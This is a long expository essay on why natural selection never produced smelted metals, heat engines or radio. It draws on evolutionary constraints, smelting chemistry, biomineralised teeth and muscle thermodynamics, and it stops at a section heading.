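# Technologies that evolution never produced: smelted metals, heat engines and radio

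## How natural selection builds, and why some inventions may lie beyond it

People smelt metal by heating ore, usually with charcoal to remove the oxygen, until the metal separates from the rock. They run heat engines, which turn part of a flow of heat into motion, and signal by radio, using electromagnetic waves far longer than those of visible light. Biologists know of no other organism that does any of these things, although life has existed for more than three billion years.

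Estimates of life's age depend on the evidence used. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds tenuous signs of life in rocks from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago onward. Genetic evidence suggests an earlier date. Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used a molecular clock, which dates branchings in the tree of life from accumulated genetic differences. They estimated that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago. The puzzle remains even with the most cautious date, 3.5 billion years ago.

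Steam power, by contrast, is about three centuries old. Thomas Savery, an English military engineer, patented an engine to raise water by fire in 1698, when mine owners drained their pits with buckets and horses, according to the American Physical Society's *July 2, 1698* (2018). Savery's pump did not work very well, and Russell, in *In Pursuit Of Power*, credits Thomas Newcomen with the first truly practical engine, built near Dudley Castle in 1712. Radio is younger still. Maddio and Selleri (2020), in *Hertz and Marconi*, trace it from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory proof of electromagnetic waves in 1886–88 to Guglielmo Marconi, who sent a signal more than a mile in 1895 and across the Atlantic in 1901.

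People developed steam power and radio, which evolution never produced, within centuries, but metalworking took millennia. People in Anatolia and the Levant were cutting beads from bright copper ores at least 10,000 years ago, according to the Otago Daily Times' *The genius of metal*. *The Rise of Metallurgy in Eurasia* (Radivojević, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of copper smelting in the Balkans to about 5000 BC. It also reports that people there were already selecting the same black and green ores around 6200 BC, but does not claim that they smelted them then. Experiments with copper may go back further. *Early copper production by the last hunter-gatherers* (Muşkara, Bozbaş and colleagues, 2025) examines traces of copper production at Gre Fılla in Turkey, a find that Archaeology Magazine's *New Evidence Emerges on Origins of Metallurgy* (2025) described as thousands of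 years earlier than expected. Iron became widespread only around 1200 BC, the date that Popular Science's *This ‘funny-looking rock’ holds 3,000 years of Iron Age secrets* gives for the start of the Iron Age.

Seven thousand years of smelting is still only about two millionths of the history of life, so the puzzle remains even after this correction. But the human record now looks more like a long period of gradual learning than a sudden leap.

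### What selection needs

Natural selection requires variation that parents pass on to their offspring. The Australian Academy of Science's *Quirks of evolution* gives the common example of giraffes, some of which happened to have longer necks, reached leaves that others could not, survived better and left offspring with long necks. The long neck had a fitness payoff, which is the gain in survival or reproduction that a heritable trait gives its bearer now. Selection cannot favor a trait for a gain that would arrive ten thousand generations later, because the giraffe has to leave offspring today.

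Selection can only sort the variants that exist. Most possible combinations of genes have never occurred in any population, as Macmillan's *Evolution Is Constrained by History and Trade-Offs* points out, so selection has never tested them. W. W. Norton's *Constraints on What Natural Selection Can Achieve* summarises experiments in which Richard Lenski's team found that, under certain conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* adapted at a rate proportional to the supply of new variation. No supply could cover all the possibilities. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) counts the possible proteins that are 1,000 amino acids long. With 20 amino acids possible at each position, there are 20^1000, or roughly 1 followed by 1,301 zeros.

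Useful mutations also spread slowly, and most of them never spread at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, sets out the standard arithmetic in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). Let *s* be the advantage, so that bearers of a gene leave (1 + *s*) times as many offspring as non-bearers, and let *N* be the size of the population. Then, approximately:

- chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to everyone = 2*s*
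- generations it needs to do so = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A 3% advantage is large for a mutation, but a new gene with that advantage still has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population, mostly because a gene with one carrier disappears if that carrier happens not to pass it on. In a population of 100,000, a gene that does spread takes about 768 generations to do so.

The odds are much worse for inventions with several parts. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its bearers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice A has to become common first, and selection can make A common only if A gives a net advantage without B. This is the main reason biologists expect each stage in the history of a complex organ to have been useful, even if its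 use was different from what the organ does now.

"A payoff at every step" is a slight overstatement, because selection reliably blocks only harmful steps. Many mutations have no noticeable effect, and a population can accumulate them by chance. Solé and colleagues stress that a huge number of gene sequences often produce the same working molecule, so a population can drift far through these harmless variants and end up a few mutations from a new function.

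Natural selection does not look ahead. The biologist François Jacob suggested in 1977 that it resembles a tinkerer who makes new objects from whatever is lying around, a comparison that Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) repeats. An engineer, by contrast, starts from scratch and chooses materials freely. Yudkowsky contrasts selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, writing some of them only because others will need them later. This is directed design, which works towards a goal chosen in advance and allows useless intermediate stages.

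The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. People cut malachite beads because they were pretty and worked copper because it was useful, not to prepare for the Iron Age. Popular Science quotes the archaeologist Nathaniel Erb-Satullo's view that experiments by copper-workers were crucial to the development of iron. Human metallurgy also advanced through steps that brought immediate benefits, but people could persist through a few that did not and teach each other the result.

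Organisms also have to keep working while they are being built, which engineers rarely require of their machines. A shipyard can leave a hull in dry dock for a year with no engine and a hole in its side, but an embryo has to stay alive at every stage between the fertilised egg and the adult. It builds each new organ out of living cells that need food, oxygen and a tolerable temperature throughout. A lineage faces the same constraint, because every generation has to survive and reproduce for evolution to continue modifying the design.

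### Valleys and local optima

Someone who has practiced typing with two fingers for years can be fast, and any small change, such as using a third finger for the letter E, slows them down. Touch-typing with all ten fingers would be faster, but learning it means several weeks of typing worse than before. The two-finger habit is a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, even if some large change would improve it. The weeks of worse typing correspond to what biologists call a fitness valley, a range of intermediate forms, all worse than the existing design, that lie between it and a better one.

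A person learning to touch-type can decide to put up with weeks of slower typing in order to become faster later. Natural selection works roughly like a rule that keeps each day's change only if it makes that day's typing faster, and nobody following that rule would ever learn to touch-type.

The wheel is the best-known suspected case in animals. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1996, in an article that Live Science quotes, that the wheel may be an obvious engineering solution yet lie across "a deep valley" from anything an animal has. A proto-wheel that does not turn is useless. Whether a valley is too deep to cross depends on quantities such as population size. A large population can sometimes cross a narrow valley when the necessary mutations happen to occur in one lineage.

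### Three limits on what can evolve

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on human enhancement, contains the most useful classification of these limits. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if some change to the human body would be such an improvement, people have not already evolved it. One kind of answer is that evolution could not produce the change, and they divide the obstacles into fundamental inability, entrapment in a local optimum and evolutionary lag.

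Fundamental inability covers traits that evolution cannot build with proteins, water and weak chemical forces. Diamond is their clearest example. They cite a figure of more than 6.1 electronvolts to add a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, about 20 times the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Diamond tooth enamel therefore cannot evolve, even though it would be good for chewing. They put titanium skeletons in the same class and think high-performance silicon chips are also unlikely to evolve.

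They add that evolution must be unable to produce the effect itself, not just unable to produce it in one particular way. This condition matters a great deal for metal, engines and radio. No animal grows a steel axe, but beavers fell trees with their teeth. Those teeth are a near-counterpart of the axe, meaning a biological structure or process that does part of what a technology does, by other means. If a near-counterpart does the job well enough, the missing technology needs much less explanation. If there is no near-counterpart, "evolution lacked the materials" is an incomplete answer, since some other route might have been open.

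Natural selection can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers fitness even though a larger one would raise it, much as a two-finger typist has to slow down before learning to type faster. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix, which can become fatally infected where there is no surgery. Doing without one would probably have raised fitness. But if they have the facts right, a smaller appendix becomes infected more often than a larger one, so every step towards losing it lowers fitness. Other individuals can also create the trap. Peahens prefer extravagant tails, so a peacock with a more modest tail would leave few offspring, even though the species would probably do better with a signal that used fewer resources. Engineers have an advantage here because they "can think backwards" from the goal to the changes it requires.

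Evolutionary lag means that a trait could evolve but has not had time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, which is 230,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation. Lag is a good explanation for why people are imperfectly adapted to farming, but a poor one for why evolution never produced smelting or radio. Even counting only from the Cambrian explosion, when the animal body plans arose, which Solé and colleagues place 550 million years ago, there has been time for more than two thousand such spreads in succession, and most animals breed far faster than humans do. Lag can only matter here in combination with something else, such as a series of fitness valleys that each take a very long time to cross. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that the classes blur in this way.

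The absence of these technologies from every lineage does not settle which limit was at work. Solé and colleagues review an old dispute about how much of life's history was accident. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that a rerun of evolution would turn out entirely differently, while Simon Conway Morris argued that the many cases of separate lineages converging on the same design are evidence that physics and chemistry allow only a few. A technology's absence from every lineage seems to support the view that physics and chemistry set the limit.

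But the lineages are not independent trials. They all descend from one ancestor, which Moody and colleagues estimate already had around 2,600 proteins, and they all still use its basic kit. Every lineage will therefore lack any material that this kit cannot make, and any invention that lies across a fitness valley they all face. Determining which explanation applies requires looking at each technology in detail.

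### The candidate reasons

Three explanations for why evolution never produced smelted metals, heat engines or radio are worth testing. The simplest is that a technology may require high-temperature processing, which means heating a material far beyond what the proteins and liquid water in living tissue can withstand. If it does, evolution is fundamentally unable to produce it. A single organism that makes the same material at body temperature would refute this explanation.

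Serial construction means making a thing by a long ordered series of steps, often with separate tools, where nothing works until the end. Needing such a series does not by itself put a thing beyond evolution, because every embryo develops through one, and a half-formed eye in the womb sees nothing. The embryo survives because the mother or the egg keeps it alive while the eye forms, and the series could evolve because the embryo's ancestors benefited from simpler eyes that took fewer steps to build. Serial construction therefore explains why evolution never produced something only if no shorter series would have given an ancestor any benefit. The explanation is somewhat stronger where the steps need separate tools, such as a furnace or a mould, because the organism would have to evolve the tools as well.

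The third explanation, that an invention gives no benefit at small scale, has two versions that people tend to conflate. In one, a partial design is useless, like a proto-wheel that does not turn. In the other, a complete device may work when it is large but fail when it is as small as a cell or an insect. Either can produce a fitness valley. Testing the first requires looking for useful partial designs, while testing the second requires calculating whether the device would work at that size.

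An experiment with electronic circuits helps to separate two possible reasons why evolution never produced radio, a lack of benefit and a lack of materials. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a computer-run process of variation and selection that worked on a network of real transistors. The network came to pick up and use radio waves from a nearby computer. People had supplied the transistors and the computer supplied the waves, so this is very different from an animal evolving an aerial. Still, blind selection readily produced radio reception once the parts and a useful signal were available.

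All three explanations assume, perhaps wrongly, that an organism would benefit from the finished technology. Newcomen's engine was valuable because people wanted coal and metal from flooded mines, and no other animal has needed to drain a mine. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point about enhancement. They argue that what people want often differs from what raises fitness, so evolution may have failed to supply something for reasons unrelated to difficulty. This fourth possibility has to be considered first in each case, because if a complete, working heat engine would only be a burden to a fish, there is no need to ask how a fish might have evolved one step by step.

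The reasons evolution failed to produce something also matter for artificial intelligence, because some people use the evolution of human intelligence to judge the prospects for building it. If intelligence was very hard to evolve, we should expect it to be very hard to engineer only if the same obstacle applies to both. If larger brains required more food than they helped ancestral animals obtain, the intermediate steps toward human-level intelligence would have reduced fitness. Engineers don't face that obstacle, since they can fund a useless prototype and keep going. But if any method has to search through an enormous number of designs to find one that thinks well, engineers face the same difficulty as evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg allow that with the right tool a mediocre engineer can do what evolution could not, but they advise caution in using that explanation, because evolution has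 often done with primitive means what people still cannot do with their best technology.

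## Smelted metals

Metals in the ground are usually bound to other elements. Smelters get them from ores, which are rocks unusually rich in compounds of a metal with oxygen, sulphur or carbonate. Making usable metal from an ore means separating the metal atoms from the other elements, then gathering them into a piece big enough to use. A furnace does both with heat. A living cell would have to do both in water at the organism's temperature, and it can manage the first step for only some metals.

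### Inside the furnace

According to the Historical Metallurgy Society's *Iron*, a typical early iron furnace was a clay shaft about 30 centimetres wide inside, with walls more than 20 centimetres thick to keep the heat in. Smelters first roasted the ore, which cracked it so that gases could get in. They heated the furnace with burning charcoal, added ore and more charcoal at the top, and pumped in air near the bottom with bellows.

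Charcoal is mostly carbon. When it burns in a limited supply of air it gives off carbon monoxide, a gas that readily takes up a second oxygen atom. In the furnace that atom comes from the ore:

- 2C + O2 → 2CO
- Fe2O3 + CO → 2FeO + CO2
- FeO + CO → Fe + CO2

Each iron atom in an ore has lost two or three electrons to oxygen. Smelting gives the electrons back, which chemists call reduction. Any process that supplies electrons strongly enough will also reduce the ore, with or without a fire.

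The furnace ranged from about 500 °C at the top to 1,300 °C where the air came in. Iron melts at 1,538 °C, so it stayed solid. Small particles of iron formed inside the lumps of ore, sank into the hottest zone and welded together into a spongy mass called a bloom. Some of the iron oxide combined with silica and other stony material to form slag, a waste that melts at 1,100–1,200 °C and mostly ran off. A smith then hammered the hot bloom to squeeze out the remaining slag.

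Copper is easier to collect because it melts at 1,085 °C, below the usual smelting range of 1,100–1,200 °C given in the Historical Metallurgy Society's *Copper*. The metal therefore runs together as a liquid and separates from the slag. Smelters sometimes added other minerals to make the slag fluid. Iron oxide works well because it combines with silica, a reaction that Bourgarit (2019) includes in the basic chemistry of copper slags.

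### Why iron needs a hotter fire than copper

Carbon can take oxygen from a metal without outside help only if the reaction's change in free energy, ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, is negative. Here ΔH is the heat the reaction absorbs, T is the temperature in kelvins and ΔS is the increase in entropy (roughly, disorder).

Pulling oxygen off a metal absorbs heat, which pushes ΔG up. But it also turns solid carbon into a gas, and gases are much more disordered than solids. As Kiel University's *Free Enthalpy of Reduction Processes* explains, entropy counts for more at high temperatures, so carbon becomes better at taking oxygen as the furnace gets hotter. The data in OpenStax's *Standard Thermodynamic Properties for Selected Substances* are enough to work out where the balance tips:

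| Reaction | ΔH (kJ) | ΔS (J/K) | ΔG at 25 °C (kJ) | ΔG becomes negative at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuO + C → Cu + CO | +46.8 | +182.5 | −7.6 | −17 °C |
| FeO + C → Fe + CO | +161.5 | +158.5 | +114 | about 745 °C |
| Al2O3 + 3C → 2Al + 3CO | +1,344 | +582 | +1,171 | about 2,040 °C |

For iron, for example, the tipping point is 161,500 / 158.5 = 1,019 kelvins, or about 746 °C. These calculations treat ΔH and ΔS as constant and ignore melting, so they are approximate, especially for aluminium. Föll, in *Free Enthalpy of Reduction or Oxidation Processes*, also puts the last step of iron reduction at about 750 °C.

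O'Hare (1996), in *Ellingham Diagrams*, gives a slightly lower figure, 983 kelvins or 710 °C, and adds that carbon monoxide can reduce iron oxide below that temperature even though solid carbon can't. The OpenStax data suggest that 710 °C is still a practical threshold because hot charcoal becomes able to turn carbon dioxide back into carbon monoxide at almost exactly that temperature. This replaces the carbon monoxide used up in reducing the iron oxide, whereas at lower temperatures carbon dioxide builds up and the reaction stalls.

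Carbon could in principle reduce copper oxide at room temperature, but a mixture of copper oxide and charcoal will stay unchanged for centuries, because two solids touch at few points and their atoms hardly move. Copper smelters need fire to make carbon monoxide, speed up the reaction and melt the product. Ancient smelters could not make aluminium. Kiel University takes about 1,200 °C as the temperature limit in the part of an ancient furnace where reduction happened.

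Smelting iron with carbon does require about 700 °C, but that threshold depends on the carbon as much as on the iron. Electroplaters deposit iron from solutions in water, well below the boiling point, by supplying electrons from a power source. Cells also move electrons in water, so the furnace temperature alone doesn't determine whether a cell could produce iron metal.

### What a cell could reduce

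Chemists rank dissolved metals by their standard electrode potential, which measures in volts how readily their ions accept electrons. Electrons flow spontaneously from a substance with a lower potential to one with a higher potential. To make a metal, a living cell therefore needs an electron donor with a lower potential than the metal's.

Ferredoxins, small proteins that carry electrons in photosynthesis, are among the strongest electron donors common in biology. BioNumbers' *Mid point redox potential of ferrodoxins* gives potentials of −0.39 to −0.45 volts for plant ferredoxins. The metals' potentials come from CSB/SJU's *Standard Reduction Potentials* and the University of Central Florida's *Standard Electrode (Half-Cell) Potentials*.

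| Metal | Standard potential (V) | Potential at a millionth of the standard concentration (V) | Could a ferredoxin at −0.45 V reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | +0.80 | +0.44 | Easily |
| Copper | +0.34 | +0.16 | Easily |
| Iron | −0.44 | −0.62 | Barely, and only from a very strong solution |
| Aluminium | −1.66 | −1.78 | No |

The middle column matters because the standard values assume one mole of dissolved metal per litre, which for iron is 56 grams, far more than any cell contains. Each tenfold dilution lowers the potential by 0.059 volts divided by the number of electrons needed to reduce each ion. At concentrations closer to those in cells, iron's potential is well below what an ordinary ferredoxin can reduce, but copper and silver are still easy to reduce.

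Some bacterial proteins, however, contain clusters of iron and sulphur with potentials below −0.6 volts, and it's hard to rule out that a similar protein could have evolved to reduce iron ions to metal. Keeping the metal would be harder. In neutral water, hydrogen ions accept electrons at about −0.41 volts, so metallic iron tends to lose electrons to the water and dissolve, even without oxygen. Aluminium can't be made in water at all, because any donor strong enough to reduce aluminium ions would break up the water around them first. This is why industry makes aluminium in a bath of molten salt.

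The best-known argument that animals could make steel is the materials engineer David Taylor's essay *Why are your bones not made of steel?* (Materials Today, 2010). It gives activation energies of 30–60 kilojoules per mole for oxidising and reducing iron, compares them with 57 for the cell fuel ATP, and concludes that there is no fundamental obstacle. But activation energy is the barrier a reaction has to get over, and doesn't show whether the reaction ends at a lower energy than it began. The essay also cites haemoglobin, where a single iron ion helps to carry oxygen, as evidence that bodies already oxidise and reduce iron, but that iron is never metallic. On the OpenStax figures, changing an iron ion's charge from three to two happens at +0.77 volts, which makes it 1.2 volts easier than turning the ion into metal.

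The energy needed to make metallic iron is also a weak explanation for why animals have no iron shells, although shigeta, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Biology Stack Exchange, lists it first among the reasons. Splitting iron oxide into iron and oxygen takes at least 371 kilojoules per mole of iron, or about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. Five kilograms of iron would therefore take 33 megajoules, about as much as an adult eats in three days. Even if the body wasted nine tenths of the energy, the iron would take about a month's food, which a growing animal could spread over several years. The animal would still lack a strong enough electron donor and a way to stop the iron from rusting.

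### From crystals to a solid piece

Some bacteria make metal crystals. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this, but they class metal skeletons as something evolution is fundamentally unable to produce because, they say, there is "no way to unite [the crystals] into contiguous metal". Their evidence is a 1999 paper by Klaus and colleagues on bacteria that deposit silver. The crystals were at most about 200 nanometres across, several hundred times thinner than a sheet of paper.

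Microbiologists have since found bacteria that deposit gold and copper as well. Biofilms, layers of bacteria living on a surface, coat many natural grains of gold, and some researchers think that bacteria help the grains grow by dissolving gold and redepositing it. If they are right, bacteria already add metal to a continuous piece, although that piece is not part of an organism's body. Researchers still dispute how much of any grain came from bacteria.

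Ordinary chemistry gives a stronger reason to doubt that crystals can't be joined. In a classroom demonstration, a warm solution of silver, ammonia and glucose coats the inside of a glass flask with a mirror. Glucose is a sugar that nearly every cell uses. The ammonia keeps the silver in a form with a potential of +0.373 volts in the University of Central Florida's table, less than half the value for bare silver ions, so the metal comes out of solution gradually. Silver deposits most readily on existing silver, and neighbouring crystals grow until they meet. Manufacturers plate circuit boards with copper on the same principle, and neither process needs a furnace or an electric current.

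It is therefore too strong to say that organisms have "no way" to make continuous silver or copper. A cell that could hold a surface in place and feed it dissolved metal might well grow a continuous film, which would conduct electricity. No known organism does this, probably because joining crystals into a partial film adds no fitness benefit. Silver, gold and copper ions are poisonous, and a bacterium makes them less so by turning them into solid metal. It gets that benefit from the first crystal, whether or not the crystals touch. Selection would favor joining them only if a small joined patch were already useful.

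Bostrom and Sandberg's conclusion holds up much better for their own example, a titanium skeleton. Titanium binds oxygen nearly as strongly as aluminium does, and an organism could not make even the first crystal of the metal.

### Teeth, jaws and shells

Some animals have hard parts that contain metallic elements. These parts are not metal, although popular accounts sometimes call them that. Ragworm jaws contain zinc ions, which bind protein chains together. When researchers dissolved the zinc out of the jaw tips, the tips lost about two thirds of their hardness. Bloodworm jaws contain copper, partly as ions bound to protein and partly as atacamite, a copper mineral that contains chlorine. Leafcutter ants have zinc in the cutting edges of their jaws, and these edges become roughly three times harder as young adults take in the zinc.

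Chitons, molluscs that scrape algae off rocks, have teeth capped with magnetite, an iron oxide. Engineers measure hardness by pressing a diamond point into a surface. Measured this way, chiton teeth have a hardness of about 9 to 12 gigapascals, compared with around 8 for hardened tool steel, usually 3 to 5 for human tooth enamel, and below 1 for a ragworm's jaw. For scraping rock, a chiton's teeth are therefore similar to a steel file, but harder.

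The scaly-foot snail, which lives around hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean, covers its shell and the scales of its foot with iron sulphide. As shigeta says, the coating looks metallic but is a mineral, more like bone. In the same answer, shigeta wrongly counts the magnetic crystals inside some bacteria as reduced metal. They are also minerals, either iron oxide or iron sulphide.

Organisms have evolved ways to use iron, copper and zinc for hardness, all at low temperature and with the metal still in its oxidised form. Ceramics such as magnetite, however, lack the toughness of metals. A steel blade bends or dents under a blow that would crack a tooth, because layers of atoms in a metal can slide past one another without separating. For an animal, this difference would matter most in the skeleton.

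### Would metal bones be any better?

The Materials Today essay argues that metal would make stronger bones. Bone has a tensile strength of about 150 megapascals and a fracture toughness of 4 megapascals times the square root of a metre, and alloy steels can be ten times better on both. Metals are also much denser, so the essay compares tubes of equal length, diameter and weight, which means the metal tube has a thinner wall. The wall of a titanium-alloy bone would bear 1.3 times as much stress, but the alloy is five times as strong, so the safety margin would be nearly four times as large.

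Inside Science's *Imitating Bone Creates Stronger Steel* (2017) gives almost the opposite impression, reporting that bone carries about the same load as stainless steel at a quarter to a fifth of the weight. Both can be right because steels vary widely in strength. Ordinary soft stainless steel starts to deform permanently at around 200 megapascals, not far above the strength of bone. The essay's figures are for high-strength alloys, which need careful control of composition and heat treatment. An animal that had only just evolved metal would be much more likely to have the soft kind.

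The comparison is similarly mixed for stiffness. Steel is about 13 times as stiff as bone and four times as dense, so a steel tube of the same weight and diameter as a bone would be about three times as stiff. But evolution can change a bone's diameter quite easily, and most of steel's advantage goes away when the bone can be thicker. For a solid rod whose thickness can vary, resistance to bending at a given weight depends on the square root of the material's stiffness, divided by its density. On that measure bone scores about 1.9, steel 1.8 and titanium alloy 2.4.

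The metals that a cell could most easily make would make poor bones. Pure copper is more than four times as dense as bone and, according to the Historical Metallurgy Society, too soft for most uses in tools and castings. Silver is softer and denser than copper. High-strength steel and titanium would make good bones, but cells can barely make them or can't make them at all.

Bone also repairs itself. Walking and running open tiny cracks, which living cells inside the bone continually find and mend. Without this repair, according to the Materials Today essay, people's bones would fail from fatigue within a few years. The essay argues that titanium wouldn't need mending, since it can take more than five times the everyday stress on a bone indefinitely, and that a metal bone would bend in a fall and could be bent back. A surgeon could do this for a patient, but a wild antelope couldn't straighten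 its own bent leg, whereas a broken bone has at least some chance of healing on its own.

Bone also thickens with exercise and wastes away without it, as Trinity College Dublin's *Professor of Materials Engineering David Taylor Gives Inaugural Lecture* (2009) describes. A child's thigh bone has to grow longer and wider for well over a decade while supporting the child's weight. Cells reshape bone by dissolving old mineral in one place and laying down new mineral in another. To reshape iron, they would have to turn the metal back into ions and then reduce the ions again, at the unfavourable voltages given above.

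Surgeons know from implants that metal can cause problems in the body. *Bioinspired functional materials for biomedical applications* describes how body fluids corrode traditional metal implants, which then leak toxic ions into the surrounding tissue. Metal is also so much stiffer than bone that an implant takes over the load, and the unstrained bone next to it can waste away until the implant comes loose. An animal with a wholly metal skeleton would avoid this bone loss, but its ancestors would have had skeletons that were part metal and part bone, with a weak joint wherever the two met. These intermediate forms would plausibly have been less fit than animals with ordinary bone (a fitness valley), though nobody has measured by how much.

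The case for metal bones is therefore strongest for a fully evolved skeleton, made from a good alloy, in an animal that has stopped growing. Evolution would have to start at small scale and with poor metal, where metal bones may offer no advantage.

### From native copper to iron

People also started with poor metal and small amounts, but their first steps were much easier. Native copper occurs in the ground as metal and can be shaped by hammering alone, and people in the Near East were working it by about 8000 BC. The early copper smelters of the fifth millennium BC probably used nearly pure malachite and azurite, according to *From Ores to Metals*. These bright green and blue minerals are about 60% copper by mass, while the rock at a large modern mine in Arizona averages 0.25%. People were already collecting such ores for beads and pigment before they had any reason to heat them.

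The equipment could be very simple. In *Experimental Smelting of Local Copper Ores from Moravia*, archaeologists built a small bowl-shaped furnace, partly sunk into the ground, and supplied it with air from bellows or from blowpipes made of elder wood. They got metal from both local ores they tried. The first smelters may have produced only droplets of copper in a lump of slag. They would have had to crush the slag to get the droplets out, but they could then melt them together.

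Smiths first made better alloys by luck. Some copper ores contain arsenic, which makes the metal harder, and smiths of the early Bronze Age seem to have noticed and used this effect. Tin bronze was more deliberate, since it contains far more tin than most copper ores do. It reached Britain towards the end of the third millennium BC.

The first iron, like the first copper, needed no smelting. Erb-Satullo's 2019 review, *The Innovation and Adoption of Iron in the Ancient Near East*, finds that the iron beads from Gerzeh in Egypt, dated to about 3400–3100 BC, were made from meteorites, as were most other iron objects from before 2000 BC. Small-scale smelting probably began in Anatolia early in the second millennium BC. Iron then remained rare for nearly a thousand years, until the start of the Iron Age.

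Copper-workers could have come across iron smelting because a copper furnace, at 1,100–1,200 °C, is already hundreds of degrees above the point at which carbon can reduce iron oxide. If smelters added iron oxide to thin the slag, and the fire was rich enough in carbon monoxide, some of the iron would have come out as metal. It would have looked unimpressive beside the bright pool of liquid copper, because iron at that temperature stays a solid, slaggy sponge that is useless until someone hammers it hot.

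A 2025 reanalysis, summarised in Cranfield University's *How a 3000 year old copper smelting site could be key*, found that workers at Kvemo Bolnisi, a 3,000-year-old workshop in southern Georgia, smelted copper using haematite, an iron oxide, as a flux. A flux helps slag form and raises the yield of copper. The workers clearly recognised iron oxide as a separate substance and added it to the furnace on purpose. Excavators in the 1950s had found heaps of slag and haematite at the workshop and taken it for an early iron smelter.

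That makes the old theory that copper smelters invented iron smelting more believable, but it doesn't prove it. Kvemo Bolnisi is about a thousand years younger than the first smelted iron in Anatolia, so the inventors of iron smelting can't have learned from this workshop. The site shows that copper-workers did this sort of thing, and earlier ones may have too. Direct evidence from the right period is scarce. Erb-Satullo finds no substantial remains of iron smelting in the Middle East from before 1000 BC, and the oldest known ironworking debris is a corroded lump three centimetres wide, which could have come from a smith's hearth instead of a smelter's.

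Iron becomes much harder than bronze only if smiths add carbon and cool it quickly in water. Erb-Satullo finds little evidence that they did so consistently when iron first became common, so being better than bronze does not explain why iron first spread. Long before then, Assyrian merchants in Anatolia recorded prices for iron of up to 40 times its weight in silver, so even a few grams of bad iron from a furnace were worth selling.

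## Heat engines

The boiler and cylinder of a steam engine need metal, but heat engines in general do not. They need a flow of heat and a material that changes as it warms. Muller (2009), in *Emergence of Animals from Heat Engines*, notes that engineers have designed heat engines around rubber, which contracts when heated, and that the proteins collagen and elastin contract in the same way. Convection in a hot spring is an even simpler heat engine, and it occurs naturally. Warm water rises, cools and sinks again, and the current can move objects. A lack of suitable materials is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that no animal runs on heat.

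### The Carnot limit

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. In the textbook version, described in *Identifying Student Difficulties with Entropy, Heat Engines, and the Carnot Cycle* (2015), the working material returns to its original state at the end of each cycle, so the engine can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

No engine can turn all the heat into work. Heat Q entering at temperature T brings in entropy Q/T, and since the working material ends each cycle as it began, the engine has to get rid of at least that much entropy. It does so by releasing heat at the cold side. In a power plant the cooling towers do this job, as *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) explains. If the engine takes in heat Qh at temperature Th and releases Qc at Tc, with temperatures in kelvins, then:

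- work done: W = Qh − Qc
- second law of thermodynamics: Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th
- efficiency: W/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

Under the Carnot limit, an animal at 37 °C (310 K) in air at 20 °C (293 K) could turn at most 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%, of its body heat into work. To reach 25% with the same cold side, the hot side would have to be at 391 K, or about 118 °C. An engine deep inside the body would need about 140 °C to reach 25%, because its waste heat would go into tissue already at 37 °C. A real engine would do worse, since these figures assume a perfect one that runs infinitely slowly.

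### How muscle gets around it

Human muscle reaches a maximum efficiency of about 25% in healthy people, according to *Locomotion as a Powerful Model to Study Integrative Physiology*. Physiologists once thought that muscle might work like a steam engine. In the Nobel Prize *Award ceremony speech*, Johansson (1923) said they had given up the idea because parts of the muscle fibre would have had to withstand temperatures far above 100 °C.

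Archibald Hill, one of that day's prizewinners, had measured the heat that frog muscles give off. Hill (1923), in *The Mechanism of Muscular Contraction*, called the muscle fibre "in principle an isothermal machine", meaning it works at a practically constant temperature. A frog's thigh muscle at 20 °C warmed by no more than 0.003 °C in a twitch. A heat engine running on that difference could be at most 0.001% efficient.

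Hill's instrument measured the muscle as a whole, so this result can't exclude hotter spots that were too small and brief to register. But Hill also found that a muscle deprived of oxygen for several hours gave off the same heat during a twitch, with the same timing, as one in pure oxygen. The muscle used oxygen only afterwards, while it recovered. Hill compared the muscle to a rechargeable battery, which delivers energy without burning anything and needs an outside supply only to recharge. Similarly, someone who runs 100 metres flat out needs about four extra litres of oxygen and takes them in over the next five minutes.

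The direct fuel for the contraction is ATP, not lactic acid as Hill thought. Splitting ATP lets a protein called myosin change shape and pull on a neighbouring filament, so chemical energy becomes motion without first becoming heat. *Cross-bridge mechanics estimated from skeletal muscles' work-loop responses to impacts* cites an efficiency for this step of about 21% of the available energy in a fast mouse muscle and 45% in a slow tortoise muscle. These figures leave out the energy used to make the ATP, so they are not directly comparable with the 25% for people.

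A machine that gets work directly from a chemical reaction at constant temperature has a much higher limit than Carnot's. The most work it can do equals the free energy of the reaction, which for glucose and oxygen is slightly more than the heat they release when burned. Engineers use the same principle in fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity without burning it. *Life explained by heat engines* (Muller, 2012) describes mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make most of its ATP, as essentially fuel cells.

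### Heat leaks out of small things

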